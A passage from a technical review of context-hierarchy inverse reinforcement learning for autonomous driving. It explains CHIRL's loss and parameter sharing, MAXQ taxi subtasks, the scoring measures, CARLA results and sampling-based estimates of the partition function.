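$$R(s,c)=f_2\big(f_1(\varphi(s);\,\theta_{\text{rule}});\,\theta_{\text{intention}}\big).$$

The module f<sub>1</sub> might learn to mark the legal lanes, and f<sub>2</sub> might learn to reward the legal lane of the road that the driver wants to enter. But training doesn't guarantee this division, because the demonstrations constrain only the final reward.

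Suppose engineers have 60 recordings, ten for each of the six junction contexts. If they trained a separate reward function for each context, they would fit each one to ten recordings. With CHIRL, they fit the parameters for left-hand traffic to 30 recordings and the parameters for turning right to 20.

### The loss and its gradient

Like other maximum-entropy methods, CHIRL assumes that the expert usually picks good actions and sometimes picks slightly worse ones. For each context c, it uses a "soft" version of Bellman's equation:

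$$Q_c(s,a)=R(s,c)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c(s'),\qquad V_c(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_c(s,a)}.$$

Q is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The ordinary equation would set V to the highest Q, while the soft one lets every action contribute. The probability of an action is then

$$\pi_c(a\mid s)=e^{Q_c(s,a)-V_c(s)}.$$

If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the model picks the better one 73% of the time.

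The likelihood of the data is the product of these probabilities over all steps t of all pieces i. It is a joint likelihood, since pieces with different contexts depend on some of the same parameters. Training minimises its negative logarithm plus two penalties on large parameters:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i,t}\log\pi_{c_i}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

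The λ<sub>1</sub> penalty pushes unneeded parameters to exactly zero, and the λ<sub>2</sub> penalty discourages any single parameter from growing very large. Gao and colleagues set λ<sub>2</sub> to 0.8 in all four of their experiments, but set λ<sub>1</sub> to 2 for junctions and 0.001 elsewhere. They report that these values had a large effect on performance, and they tuned them for each method they compared.

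To find the gradient, Gao and colleagues differentiate Q − V at every recorded step. The derivative of V(s) with respect to the reward of some state is the number of visits that the policy expects to make to that state when it starts from s. Along a recorded piece, most of these expected counts cancel from one step to the next. What remains of the data term L<sub>D</sub> is

$$\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial R}=\mu_R-\mu_D,$$

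where μ<sub>R</sub> holds the visits expected from the starting states of the pieces and μ<sub>D</sub> holds the visits in the demonstrations. This is the gradient that Wulfmeier and colleagues used for deep IRL, with the sign reversed because CHIRL minimises a loss instead of maximising a likelihood.

The new part is where the error goes. The parameters θ<sub>v</sub> for a value v, such as left-hand traffic, receive a contribution from every context that includes v:

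$$\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial\theta_v}=\sum_{c\,\ni\,v}\;\sum_s\big(\mu_{R,c}(s)-\mu_{D,c}(s)\big)\frac{\partial R(s,c)}{\partial\theta_v}.$$

The training procedure works through the contexts as follows:

1. Take the pieces recorded in one context and connect the modules along its path, using the parameter sets for its values.
2. Compute the rewards, find the policy with the soft Bellman update and add up the expected visits, as in deep IRL. The visits start from the states where the recorded pieces began.
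3. Subtract the demonstrated visits, pass the difference back through the modules, and adjust the parameter sets on the path.

Each round then repeats this for the other contexts. The method still needs the inner loop, and now has to run it for each context. Training lasted 500 rounds in each experiment.

The printed pseudocode for the expected visits moves the visit probabilities forward one step at a time but omits the sum over steps that Wulfmeier and colleagues include. Taken literally, it would return where the car is likely to be at the end instead of how often it visits each state. The gradient requires the sum, so this is probably an error in the write-up.

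### What one demonstration teaches other contexts

To illustrate the sharing with invented numbers, suppose the only decision is which lane to use. Let x be +1 for the left lane and −1 for the right lane. The traffic-rule module multiplies x by a, and the intention module multiplies the result by b, so the reward is bax. Initially, a is 0.2 for left-hand traffic and −0.2 for right-hand traffic, and b is 0.5 for every intention.

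A British driver turns left from the left lane. The current rewards are 0.1 for the left lane and −0.1 for the right, so the model gives the left lane a probability of 0.55. Expected minus demonstrated visits are −0.45 for the left lane and +0.45 for the right. Backpropagating these differences gives a gradient of −0.18 for b and −0.45 for a. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient, without penalties, raises b for turning left to 0.518 and a for left-hand traffic to 0.245.

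| Context | Reward of left lane before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, turn left (the one demonstrated) | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Britain, straight on | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| France, turn left | −0.100 | −0.104 |
| France, straight on | −0.100 | −0.100 |

The British recording makes the left lane more attractive for a British car going straight. It also makes the left lane slightly less attractive for a French car turning left, because the model has learned that being in the legal lane matters when turning left. A single reward trained on the pooled data would have made the left lane more attractive in both countries.

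Sharing can also spread mistakes. If the parameter a for right-hand traffic had started at +0.2, the same update would have drawn the French car further into the wrong lane, and only French recordings could have corrected this. Real turns are also less alike than the example suggests. A left turn stays on the near side of the road in Britain but crosses oncoming traffic in France. One parameter set for "turn left" can serve both only if the traffic-rule module passes on the information that distinguishes them.

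Sharing would be most useful for combinations of contexts that nobody has recorded. A learner trained on French recordings of driving straight on and British recordings of left turns has parameters for every part of a French left turn, so CHIRL can assemble a reward for that turn. Gao and colleagues do not report a test that withholds a combination from training.

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) ran such tests in *ConTraIRL*, although not on driving. Each context pairs a dynamics setting, such as the amount of friction, with a goal, such as a target speed. The learner sees complete expert recordings for some pairs, then has to learn a reward for a pair whose setting and goal it has seen only separately.

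Their method trains one network to describe a state's dynamics and another to describe its goal. For states at the same stage of the task, training makes the dynamics descriptions similar if the dynamics match, even when the goals differ, and makes the goal descriptions similar if the goals match, even when the dynamics differ. The reward adds up how closely a state resembles the expert's states in dynamics and in goal. This explicitly encourages a separation that may or may not arise in CHIRL. On four simulated control benchmarks, the method earned higher returns on unseen pairs of dynamics and goal than the methods it was compared with, and it also had a higher success rate on simulated assistive-robotics tasks. It still needed labels for the dynamics, goal and stage, and a few expert states from the new pair.

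### How many parameter sets does CHIRL need?

Gao and colleagues illustrate the reduction in parameter sets with four context variables that have 20, 30, 10 and 20 values. Learning separately for every combination takes 20 × 30 × 10 × 20 = 120,000 parameter sets. They report that CHIRL needs 1,250, though the formula they print adds up to 1,230.

A more important discrepancy is that the formula seems to count sequences of values along paths in the graph, but the paper's definition assigns one parameter set to each value of each variable. That would give only 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 = 80 parameter sets.

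The difference affects what the method can share. For the junction, the possible counts are:

| How parameters are assigned | Parameter sets |
|---|---|
| One complete reward per context | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| One set per value | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| One set per path to a node | 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 |

With one parameter set per path, "turn left" would have different parameters in Britain and France. The car would then learn nothing about left turns in one country from recordings made in the other, and only the traffic-rule parameters would be shared between intentions. The comparison with 120,000 would also be misleading. If the graph has only 1,230 paths, it has at most 1,230 contexts, so a learner with a separate reward for each context would need at most 1,230 parameter sets.

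With one parameter set per value, the saving is larger than the published figure. This reading also better fits the claim that contexts share data. The number of parameter sets is only a rough guide to model size, because one set can contain many network layers.

### Subtasks in a taxi

Context can describe the driver's current subtask as well as the traffic rule. CHIRL's treatment of subtasks comes from MAXQ, a hierarchical reinforcement learning method that Dietterich (2000) explains with a small taxi problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

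A taxi moves on a 5 by 5 grid with four terminals. It has to pick up a passenger at one terminal and deliver them to another, or sometimes to the same one. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put them down. Each action loses 1 point, an illegal pick-up or put-down loses 10, and a delivery earns 20. The state consists of the taxi's square (25 options), the passenger's location (four terminals or inside the taxi) and the destination (four terminals), which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

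MAXQ divides the task into Get, Put and Navigate(t), where t is the terminal to drive to. Each subtask has an end condition, a list of permitted actions, and a *pseudo-reward* based on how desirable each possible ending is. The permitted actions can include other subtasks. In Get, for example, the taxi can pick up the passenger or call Navigate for any of the four terminals. A call like this is a macro-action, a single choice that stands for a series of moves. Put calls the same Navigate subtask, so the taxi has to learn only once how to reach a terminal.

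The value of the whole task breaks up in the same way. If subtask i calls action a and then continues with its own policy, its value is

$$V(i,s)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a).$$

V(a,s) is the reward collected during a, and C(i,s,a), the *completion function*, is the reward for finishing i after a. Suppose the taxi is three squares from the passenger, and the destination is five squares beyond. The reward is −3 for navigating to the passenger and −1 for the pickup, so Get is worth −4. Put is worth −5 − 1 + 20 = 14, and the whole task is worth −4 + 14 = 10. If the passenger wanted to go somewhere else, only the value of Put would change.

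That makes state abstraction possible, which means dropping the parts of the state that do not matter for a given subtask. The destination cannot affect how the taxi should fetch the passenger, and neither the passenger nor the destination matters for driving to a terminal that Get or Put has already chosen. Gao and colleagues use these reduced planning problems in CHIRL:

| Problem | State includes | States | Actions |
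|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | Taxi, passenger, destination | 500 | Four moves, pick up, put down |
| Get | Taxi, passenger | 125 | Four Navigate macro-actions, pick up |
| Put | Taxi, destination | 100 | Four Navigate macro-actions, put down |
| Navigate(t) | Taxi | 25 | Four moves |

In the planning problem for Get, the macro-action "Navigate to the red terminal" takes the taxi from any square to that terminal in one step. Its demonstrations therefore need only the taxi's start and end positions. The demonstrations for Navigate contain the individual moves.

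How much the split reduces the inner loop's work depends on the solver. If the solver checks every possible next state, the work per sweep is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That product is 1.5 million for the whole task, but totals about 138,000 for Get, Put and four versions of Navigate, which is 11 times less. The reduction is smaller for a solver that uses the fact that each action in the taxi world has only one outcome. Looking only at that outcome, it updates 1,525 state-action pairs instead of 3,000, or about half as many.

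Dividing a task into subtasks does not by itself reduce the number of values a learner must store. For the taxi task, Dietterich counts 3,000 values for ordinary reinforcement learning, one for each action in each state. The MAXQ hierarchy needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state, but only 632 with state abstraction.

CHIRL's graph for the taxi has nodes for Get, Put and Navigate. Gao and colleagues count ten contexts, which again matches counting by path: one for Get, one for Put, and one for each of Navigate's four terminals under both Get and Put. Using one parameter set per value would give six, because a trip to the red terminal is the same whether the taxi is empty or carrying a passenger.

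### When is it safe to ignore part of the state?

According to Dietterich, a subtask can safely ignore a variable that does not affect its rewards, when it ends or how the rest of its state changes. If the taxi loses 20 points for running out of fuel, however, it may incur that penalty during Navigate. Navigate must then track fuel to predict its own rewards, even though fuel should not affect the route to a terminal. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to assign the penalty to the top-level task, which controls when the taxi refuels.

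In reinforcement learning, the programmer can check these conditions once the rewards are known. In IRL, the method has to learn the reward, so the designer must decide what is irrelevant before knowing it. If a lane-following subtask leaves out the distance to parked cars, its reward cannot reflect that drivers care about it. The learner may instead attribute their behaviour to a feature the subtask does include, such as the distance from the kerb.

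Other abstractions depend on where a subtask ends. Navigating to the red terminal always leaves the taxi at that terminal, so the starting square has no effect on what follows. Dietterich gives driving onto a motorway slip road as a similar case. This works fully only without discounting, because with a discount factor below 1, a longer approach delays later rewards and makes them worth less, so the starting point matters.

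Dividing the task can also make the overall driving worse. MAXQ finds a policy in which each subtask is optimal given the subtasks it calls, but this policy is not always best for the whole task. Suppose the subtask "cross the junction" may end in either lane of the exit road. Its policy will take whichever lane is quicker to reach, even if the car must turn from the other lane 50 metres later. The pseudo-reward could favour the correct lane, but then the designer has to write part of the reward by hand. The taxi example does not have this problem because each trip has a single end point.

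### From grid worlds to images of towns

For the CARLA driving simulator, Gao and colleagues replaced the list of features with a colour image of the car's surroundings, seen from above. They chose this view because many commercial vehicles already build one from several cameras. The image is 256 by 256 pixels and moves with the car. The modules turn it into a reward map of 64 by 64 cells, each covering 4 by 4 pixels, and the planner treats the map as a grid world with 4,096 positions.

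The modules consist of standard image-processing blocks. Some compress the image into a smaller set of learned features, some expand these features into a map, and others process them further with narrow filters that need little computation. The graph again splits first into left-hand and right-hand traffic, then into turning left, turning right, going straight or following the lane, so the same image of a junction can produce eight different reward maps. In the simulator tests, these rewards predicted the demonstrations better than deep IRL with one reward for all contexts.

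Gao and colleagues argue that a map centred on the car lets the method work in any town, since people who have learned a few local skills can drive almost anywhere. Because the map has only one number per position, it can show where to drive but not how fast, and a single plan cannot represent a position that is safe now but dangerous when another car arrives in two seconds. Their method also needs a finite set of states, and they leave continuous motion planning to future work.

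### What the designer has to know in advance

Designers must supply more knowledge for CHIRL than for ordinary IRL. They must choose the context variables, their values and the arrows between them. If they include subtasks, they must also say when each one ends, which other subtasks it may call and which parts of the state it can ignore. Dietterich accepts a similar burden for MAXQ and compares the hierarchy to a program in which the programmer writes the structure and the machine fills in the contents by learning. Other methods are designed to discover subtasks from the recordings.

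Somebody must also label the recordings by context. Traffic rules are easy to label because they depend on the country, and a route planner can supply the intended turn. The start of a turn is harder to label because drivers may move towards the correct lane long before the junction. If the label changes only at the stop line, this movement counts as lane following, and the lane-following reward has to be fitted to data in which some drivers drift to one side.

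The car needs the same labels while it is driving. It runs the hierarchy like nested subroutines. Get calls Navigate, Navigate returns control when it reaches the terminal, and Get then picks up the passenger. Gao and colleagues suggest handling traffic lights this way, so that a red light selects a path to a stopping behaviour and a green light selects one that continues. This gives engineers direct control over which behaviour runs, but the car then depends on the label being correct. If the perception system labels a red light as green, CHIRL will select the reward for continuing, even if it has learned the reward for stopping well.

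## How well did the context hierarchy work in grid worlds and in CARLA?

Gao and colleagues tested CHIRL on three grid worlds and in the CARLA driving simulator. They wrote the true reward for each grid world, so they could check the learned reward against it. CARLA had no true reward, so they measured how closely the learned driving resembled the demonstrations.

### How to score a learned reward

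Expected value difference (EVD) is the amount of true reward that a car loses by acting on the learned reward. Let R* be the true reward and R the learned one, and let π* and π<sub>R</sub> be the best policies for each. Then

$$\text{EVD}=V^{\pi^*}_{R^*}-V^{\pi_R}_{R^*},$$

where both values count the true reward. In the example of the car behind the lorry, overtaking is worth 8 and staying behind is worth 2 when γ = 0.9. A learned reward that keeps the car behind the lorry therefore has an EVD of 6. A learned reward that makes the car overtake has an EVD of 0, even if its numbers look nothing like the true ones.

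Gao and colleagues cite *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) for the EVD. Multiplying every true reward by ten would also multiply the EVD by ten, so they rescale the true rewards to make their absolute values add up to 1. The EVD then cannot exceed the largest difference between the two policies in expected visits to any single state.

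The other two measures can be computed from recordings alone. One is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the recorded actions, which CHIRL also minimises during training. If the model gives three recorded actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the NLL is −log 0.36 = 1.02. A lower NLL is better. Every step adds to the total, so NLL scores are comparable only on the same recordings.

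The modified Hausdorff distance (MHD) compares the shapes of two paths. It comes from image matching, where Dubuisson and Jain (1994), in *A modified Hausdorff distance for object matching*, examined 24 ways to measure the distance between two sets of points. For driving, *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) gives the formula, which for two paths A and B is

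$$\text{MHD}(A,B)=\max\Big\{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert,\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\lVert a-b\rVert\Big\}.$$

Suppose an expert drives through the points (0, 0), (5, 0), (10, 0) and (15, 0), in metres. The car drives through (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 1), then stops. The car's points lie 0, 1 and 1 metres from the nearest expert point, an average of 0.67. The expert's points lie 0, 1, 1 and 5.10 metres from the nearest of the car's points, an average of 1.77. The MHD is the larger average, 1.77 metres. Without the second average, the MHD would not penalize the car for stopping early.

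The formula doesn't account for time or order, so a car that followed the expert's path at twice the speed, or even backwards, would have an MHD of 0.

### The grid worlds

Gao and colleagues compared CHIRL with linear maximum-entropy IRL, deep IRL with a single network, and an adapted version of hierarchical IRL (HIRL). HIRL was designed to find subtasks in the recordings by itself. The adapted version receives the context labels and learns a nearly independent reward for each context, so it shares little or no data across contexts.

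Linear IRL and deep IRL also received the context labels as extra inputs. Like the "Britain" feature earlier, a label alone does little in a weighted sum, so linear IRL was bound to struggle on these tasks. Comparisons with deep IRL and HIRL are more informative. Gao and colleagues ran every experiment ten times.

The simplest task was goal navigation on a 5 by 5 grid with barriers. A robot had to reach one of four destinations, and the context specified which one. Each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. Reaching the right destination earned 5 points. CHIRL and HIRL performed about equally well, and both had a much lower EVD than the other two methods. With only one context variable, CHIRL's hierarchy has a single level and its reward network is almost the same as HIRL's.

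The second task was a road junction on a 32 by 32 grid. Two roads crossed at a random place, each with four lanes in each direction and a central divider. The car could stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. It observed which lane it was in and whether each cell around it was road, divider or neither. The contexts were the six combinations of traffic rule and intention.

The true reward was 0 in a correct lane, −5 on the divider, +1 for getting through the junction and −10 everywhere else. CHIRL's learned reward matched it closely. Deep IRL learned the difference between left-hand and right-hand traffic, but confused going straight with turning. CHIRL was also slightly better than HIRL.

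This is the only driving task on which Gao and colleagues could check the learned reward. It is a simple task with no other vehicles, so the car never has to give way or judge a gap. The true reward also depends on exactly the variables in CHIRL's hierarchy, but a human driver's reward might depend on others.

On the taxi task, CHIRL had a lower EVD than the other three methods and trained much faster than deep IRL. Its advantage over HIRL in both EVD and training time was clearer than at the junction. The hierarchy had ten contexts and included subtasks as well as destinations, so CHIRL had more to share. It could also plan each subtask on a reduced set of states.

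### Which parts of the method helped?

Gao and colleagues used the taxi task to separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of state abstraction. They built a version of CHIRL that kept the shared reward modules but planned every subtask over all 500 states.

CHIRL learned good rewards from 64 or more recorded trajectories, with or without state abstraction. HIRL needed more data to reach a low EVD. CHIRL's advantage probably comes from sharing reward modules, since the version without state abstraction also did better than HIRL. State abstraction made training faster but barely improved the reward.

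Enlarging the grid from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20 widened the gap in training time between CHIRL and HIRL, and deep IRL no longer found a suitable reward. The full problem grows from 500 to 8,000 states, Get from 125 to 2,000, Put from 100 to 1,600 and Navigate from 25 to 400. Each is 16 times larger, so state abstraction saves the same fraction of the work as before, and the saving in seconds grows because there is more work. The wider gap therefore does not necessarily mean that CHIRL scales better.

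Gao and colleagues also credit part of CHIRL's performance to reusing whole subtasks, such as Navigate, which is part of both Get and Put, but they did not test this separately or repeat the ablations on a driving task. The taxi task divides neatly into subtasks that can ignore most of the state, so the benefits may be larger there than in driving.

### Path distances in CARLA

In CARLA, the methods learned reward maps from overhead images, with eight combinations of traffic rule and intention as contexts. Gao and colleagues left out linear IRL, which they expected to do worse than deep IRL on images. They scored whole routes from start to destination, and then the intersections alone:

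| Method | MHD, full routes | MHD, intersections | NLL, full routes | NLL, intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep IRL | 0.713 m | 2.248 m | 12.548 | 12.809 |
| HIRL with context labels | 0.542 m | 0.434 m | 12.332 | 11.998 |
| CHIRL | 0.440 m | 0.234 m | 12.115 | 11.808 |

At intersections, CHIRL's paths were about two metres closer to the demonstrations than deep IRL's. HIRL's paths were already 1.81 metres closer, so about 90% of the improvement came with separate rewards for each context. Sharing modules between contexts added the remaining 20 centimetres.

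The 20-centimetre reduction is 46% of HIRL's remaining distance and much larger than the standard deviations of about one centimetre. But in a lane around 3.5 metres wide, an error of 2.25 metres can put a car in the wrong lane, while errors of 43 and 23 centimetres usually would not. A team with labelled recordings would therefore have got most of the practical benefit from learning a separate reward for each context.

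Sharing may matter more when recordings are scarce. Gao and colleagues varied the number of trajectories in the grid worlds but give only one set of results for CARLA, where HIRL might have caught up with more recordings or fallen further behind with fewer.

On full routes, separate rewards account for 63% of the improvement over deep IRL and sharing for 37%. The total gain is only 27 centimetres, because context matters less where the car is just following its lane. If the distance on a full route is roughly an average over its length, and intersections make up about 14% of that length, then intersections could account for the entire difference between deep IRL and CHIRL, and CHIRL may have had no advantage on the rest of the road.

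The methods rank in the same order by NLL, but the size of the gaps is hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues note that their NLL is on a logarithmic scale and that the actual difference is therefore large. An NLL is already a logarithm. If they mean only that, the gap of 0.433 on full routes implies that CHIRL gave the recordings about 1.5 times the probability that deep IRL did. If they took a second logarithm, CHIRL's NLL was about 35% lower than deep IRL's.

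### What a short path distance can hide

The same average distance can come from small errors on every drive or from a few completely wrong turns. Suppose an expert drives 20 metres to a junction, turns right and drives another 20 metres. If points are marked every metre, a car that goes straight on instead has an MHD of 5.25 metres. CHIRL's average of 0.234 metres could therefore come from small errors on every drive, or from one wrong turn in 22 drives with all the others perfect. Deep IRL's average could mean that 43% of its drives went the wrong way.

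Gao and colleagues don't report collisions or completed routes, which would help to distinguish these cases. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* reports a success rate in CARLA. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal within twice as many steps as the expert took, without hitting pavements or other obstacles. Deep IRL succeeded on 89% of drives in a town absent from training, with an MHD of 4.331. A method that also built a labelled map of its surroundings reduced the MHD by 41%, to 2.538, but raised the success rate by only four percentage points, to 93%.

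The same experiment suggests why extra inputs may not have improved deep IRL enough in the CHIRL tests. When the researchers added the type of object in each cell to deep IRL's inputs, its success rate fell to 87%. They suspect the additional inputs made the network overfit.

A more striking example comes from real driving. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, learned reward maps from people driving a modified golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. They measured the MHD, then drew artificial paths that would cause a collision and checked whether each reward map could tell them from paths that people had driven. They set the threshold for an acceptable path strictly enough to reject every collision:

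| Reward map | MHD | Drivable paths wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.284 | 44% |
| Learned, standard network | 0.221 | 47% |
| Learned, network that pools nearby cells | 0.230 | 100% |
| Learned, network that combines two scales | 0.200 | 21% |

The pooling network matched human paths more closely than the hand-written map did, but at this threshold it rejected every drivable path, which made it useless. Ranking by MHD alone would have put it above the hand-written map, which still left a way through more than half the time.

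The way IRL trains helps explain such failures. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) notes that the error signal is concentrated around places that the drivers or the planner visited. Elsewhere, the network's output depends on what it learned from places that look similar. The learned maps in that paper showed false obstacles from about 13 metres ahead, the length of the training trajectories. Scores based on demonstrated paths are unlikely to expose such faults, because they test the reward mainly where people drove.

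### Who drove, and what else is missing?

Gao and colleagues link to their CARLA demonstration data but do not report who or what drove the car, or how many trajectories they used. In their results table, they describe lower scores as closer to human behaviour, but this is not good evidence that people drove, because the sentence is almost identical to one in the Milton Keynes work, which did use human drivers.

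In the CARLA study that measured success rates, the expert was a navigation program supplied with the simulator. It recorded 100 trajectories in each town, following the shortest route through fixed waypoints and keeping to its lane. This makes it very consistent, so matching it to within 23 centimetres is easier than matching 13 people with different habits. Gao and colleagues do not say whether the test routes came from towns absent from training, so the results give little support to their argument that CHIRL can drive anywhere once it has learned the local skills.

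The comparison leaves out hand-written rewards and behaviour cloning. It also leaves out adversarial methods, which train one network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and use its output as a reward. Gao and colleagues explain that they kept to methods that plan over a finite set of states because exact planning made the measures easier to compute. But adversarial methods can handle continuous motion, which CHIRL does not.

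All the tests also supplied the context labels, so none measured how much a late or wrong label would harm the driving.

### Later work

No independent replication of CHIRL seems to have appeared. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which shares two authors with the CHIRL paper, concerns planning a short way ahead at a time, not context hierarchies. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a similar two-level structure, with a task variable that stays fixed throughout an episode and local variables that change within it, but it is a different method and does not test CHIRL's results.

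A smaller CARLA experiment illustrates the problem that separate rewards are meant to solve. In *Simulating driving behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bonsu (2023) applied linear maximum-entropy IRL to a car that could only brake or continue at 30 km/h. The reward had one feature for seeing a red light and another for the remaining distance to the destination. The expert was again a program, and it met a red light in 98 of its 199 trajectories.

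The learned weight on seeing a red light was *positive*, at 6.25. The expert always stopped as soon as a red light came into view, so it spent many steps with one in sight, and the algorithm learned to reward this. Under the learned reward, the car drove right up to the light and waited at the last point from which it could still see red. It crossed correctly on green, even at a junction it had not seen before. But Bonsu notes that if each step made much less progress towards the destination, the reward would favour never crossing. Treating the light's colour as a context, as Gao and colleagues suggest, might avoid this, but neither they nor Bonsu tested it.

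## How can the planning inside each training step be made cheaper?

CHIRL's reward maps for CARLA have 4,096 positions. If the car can stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, it has nine moves at each position. A planner that needs 100 sweeps then performs 4,096 × 9 × 100 updates, or about 3.7 million, for one reward map at one training step. Eight contexts and 500 rounds of training raise the total to about 15 billion, even with one map per context.

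Planning is manageable when the map records only the car's position. Adding 20 possible speeds and 36 headings multiplies the number of states by 720, and each reward map then takes about 2.7 billion updates per training step. State abstraction shrinks the problem for subtasks that can ignore much of the state, but IRL still has to solve the smaller problem again whenever the reward changes.

### The partition function

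Maximum-entropy IRL plans at every step because it requires the partition function Z(θ), the sum of e<sup>reward</sup> over all possible trajectories. Dividing a trajectory's e<sup>reward</sup> by Z(θ) gives its probability, which is how the method calculates how likely the expert's driving was. In the example of the car behind the lorry, Z had only three terms and came to 11.11.

A real car can steer and accelerate by any amount, so the sum becomes an integral over all trajectories τ:

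$$Z(\theta)=\int e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau .$$

Describing five seconds of driving takes 100 numbers if the acceleration and steering angle change every tenth of a second. Trying just ten values for each number would produce 10<sup>100</sup> trajectories. The integral over trajectories, called the partition function, also has no general formula when the reward is a neural network or depends on other cars. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) describes computing the partition function as the main computational challenge in this kind of IRL.

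Most trajectories contribute almost nothing to Z. One that scores 10 points below the best contributes only 1/22,000 as much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to concentrate on the trajectories that contribute most, or to avoid computing Z at all.

### Sampling trajectories once

The simplest approach is to generate a finite set of candidate trajectories and treat them as the only options. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, do this separately for each recorded drive, using K candidates with the same start and goal conditions:

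$$Z_i(\theta)\approx\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau_m)}.$$

The gradient is again the demonstrated features minus the expected features, but the expectation is now a weighted average over K candidates. The candidates come from a three-step sampler:

1. It lays out paths as chains of points. One force keeps each chain taut, another pushes it away from obstacles, and a third pulls it towards the lane centre. A search keeps the collision-free paths on which the forces are small.
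2. A steering controller follows each jagged path, which produces a smooth path that a car could drive.
3. The sampler finds the quickest speed profile that respects the car's acceleration limits and adds variations around it. If another car is approaching, it does this once for yielding and once for going first.

None of these steps depends on the reward, so the sampler runs only once, which took about a minute for the whole training set. Each training step then only rescores the same candidates.

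Wu and colleagues tested the method on recorded traffic at two American roundabouts. They trained on 80 drives without interaction and 150 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another, then tested on 33 such drives and 83 such pairs. The reward had four features for speed, acceleration and jerk, plus two for closeness to the other car in the merging scenes.

They compared it with two other ways of estimating Z. One approximates the reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function, which makes the integral solvable. The other replaces the integral with the best trajectory, which an optimiser has to find again after every change to the reward.

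| Estimate of Z | Training time, without / with interaction | Mean distance from human, without / with interaction | Same measure on unfamiliar roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 6 / 5 min | 0.21 / 0.066 m | 0.74 / 0.072 m |
| Quadratic approximation | 60 / 90 min | 0.23 / 0.14 m | 0.90 / 0.16 m |
| Single best trajectory | 1,800 / 1,260 min | 0.29 / 0.14 m | 0.89 / 0.17 m |

The faster method saves a lot of time and was also at least as accurate. It beat the quadratic approximation by only two centimetres on drives without interaction, where the distances varied by six to nine centimetres, but it halved the distance in merging scenes. These were open-loop tests, and the candidates' goal conditions came from the recording, so the planner already had some information about where the driver was going.

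The drawback is that training can fit the reward only to differences between the candidate trajectories. Every candidate avoids collisions, so training provides no evidence that collisions are bad, and a planner that uses the reward needs its own collision check. This may also explain why the two closeness features had surprisingly small weights in merging scenes, 0.022 and 0.007, compared with 1 for longitudinal acceleration. The sampler had already removed the trajectories that closeness would have penalised most, so the weights may not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that people care most about longitudinal acceleration.

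Sets of candidate trajectories suit driving because many planners, including the Volkswagen one described earlier, produce them anyway. DriveIRL and TreeIRL, two systems tested in real cars, also score candidates.

### When the driver's own manoeuvre is missing

A sampler that misses what the driver did can badly distort the learned reward. Consider again the 100 drivers behind the lorry. Thirty moved over at once (3 units of progress and one cut-in), 50 waited for a gap (1 unit and no cut-in), and 20 stayed behind (neither). The weights that IRL learns depend on which of these manoeuvres the sampler produces:

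| Candidate set | Weight on progress | Weight on cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| All three manoeuvres | 0.92 | −2.34 |
| Waiting missing, recorded features unchanged | Rises without limit | Falls without limit |
| Waiting missing, those drivers counted as staying behind | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| All three, but with ten copies of staying behind | 3.22 | −6.95 |

In the second row, the drivers average 1.4 units of progress and 0.3 cut-ins. The only candidates left are moving over at once and staying behind, so a model that averages 0.3 cut-ins can average only 0.9 units of progress. No weights match both averages, and training keeps pushing the weights further apart. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened when they estimated Z from small batches. They remedied this by adding the demonstrations to the samples, which in this example restores the first row exactly.

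Wu and colleagues' printed training formula leaves the recorded drive out of the sum, although their test formula includes it. This omission matters less with a dense set of candidates, because one of them will usually be close to the recorded drive. Their penalty on large weights keeps the weights finite but does not make them correct.

The third row shows what can happen if the program replaces each recorded drive with its nearest candidate, as the Volkswagen researchers did. Waiting is closer in its features to staying behind than to moving over at once, so the program counts 70 drivers as staying behind and, if training starts from zero, learns a reward that penalises progress. With thousands of candidates the nearest one is usually a much better match, but a rare manoeuvre could still have no close equivalent.

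Even a complete set can distort the weights if it contains many near-copies. In the last row, staying behind counts ten times in Z, so the weights have to become much larger to match the data, in which only 20 drivers stayed behind. The standard correction is importance weighting, which divides each candidate's contribution by how likely the sampler was to produce it. Each of the ten copies then counts one tenth as much, and the fit recovers the original weights.

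Wu and colleagues instead group candidates with similar features and resample them so that the groups are about equal in size. On drives without interaction, this reduced the mean distance from the human, from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging scenes, it made the recorded drives more likely under the model but slightly increased the distance, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

### Planning exactly for a short horizon

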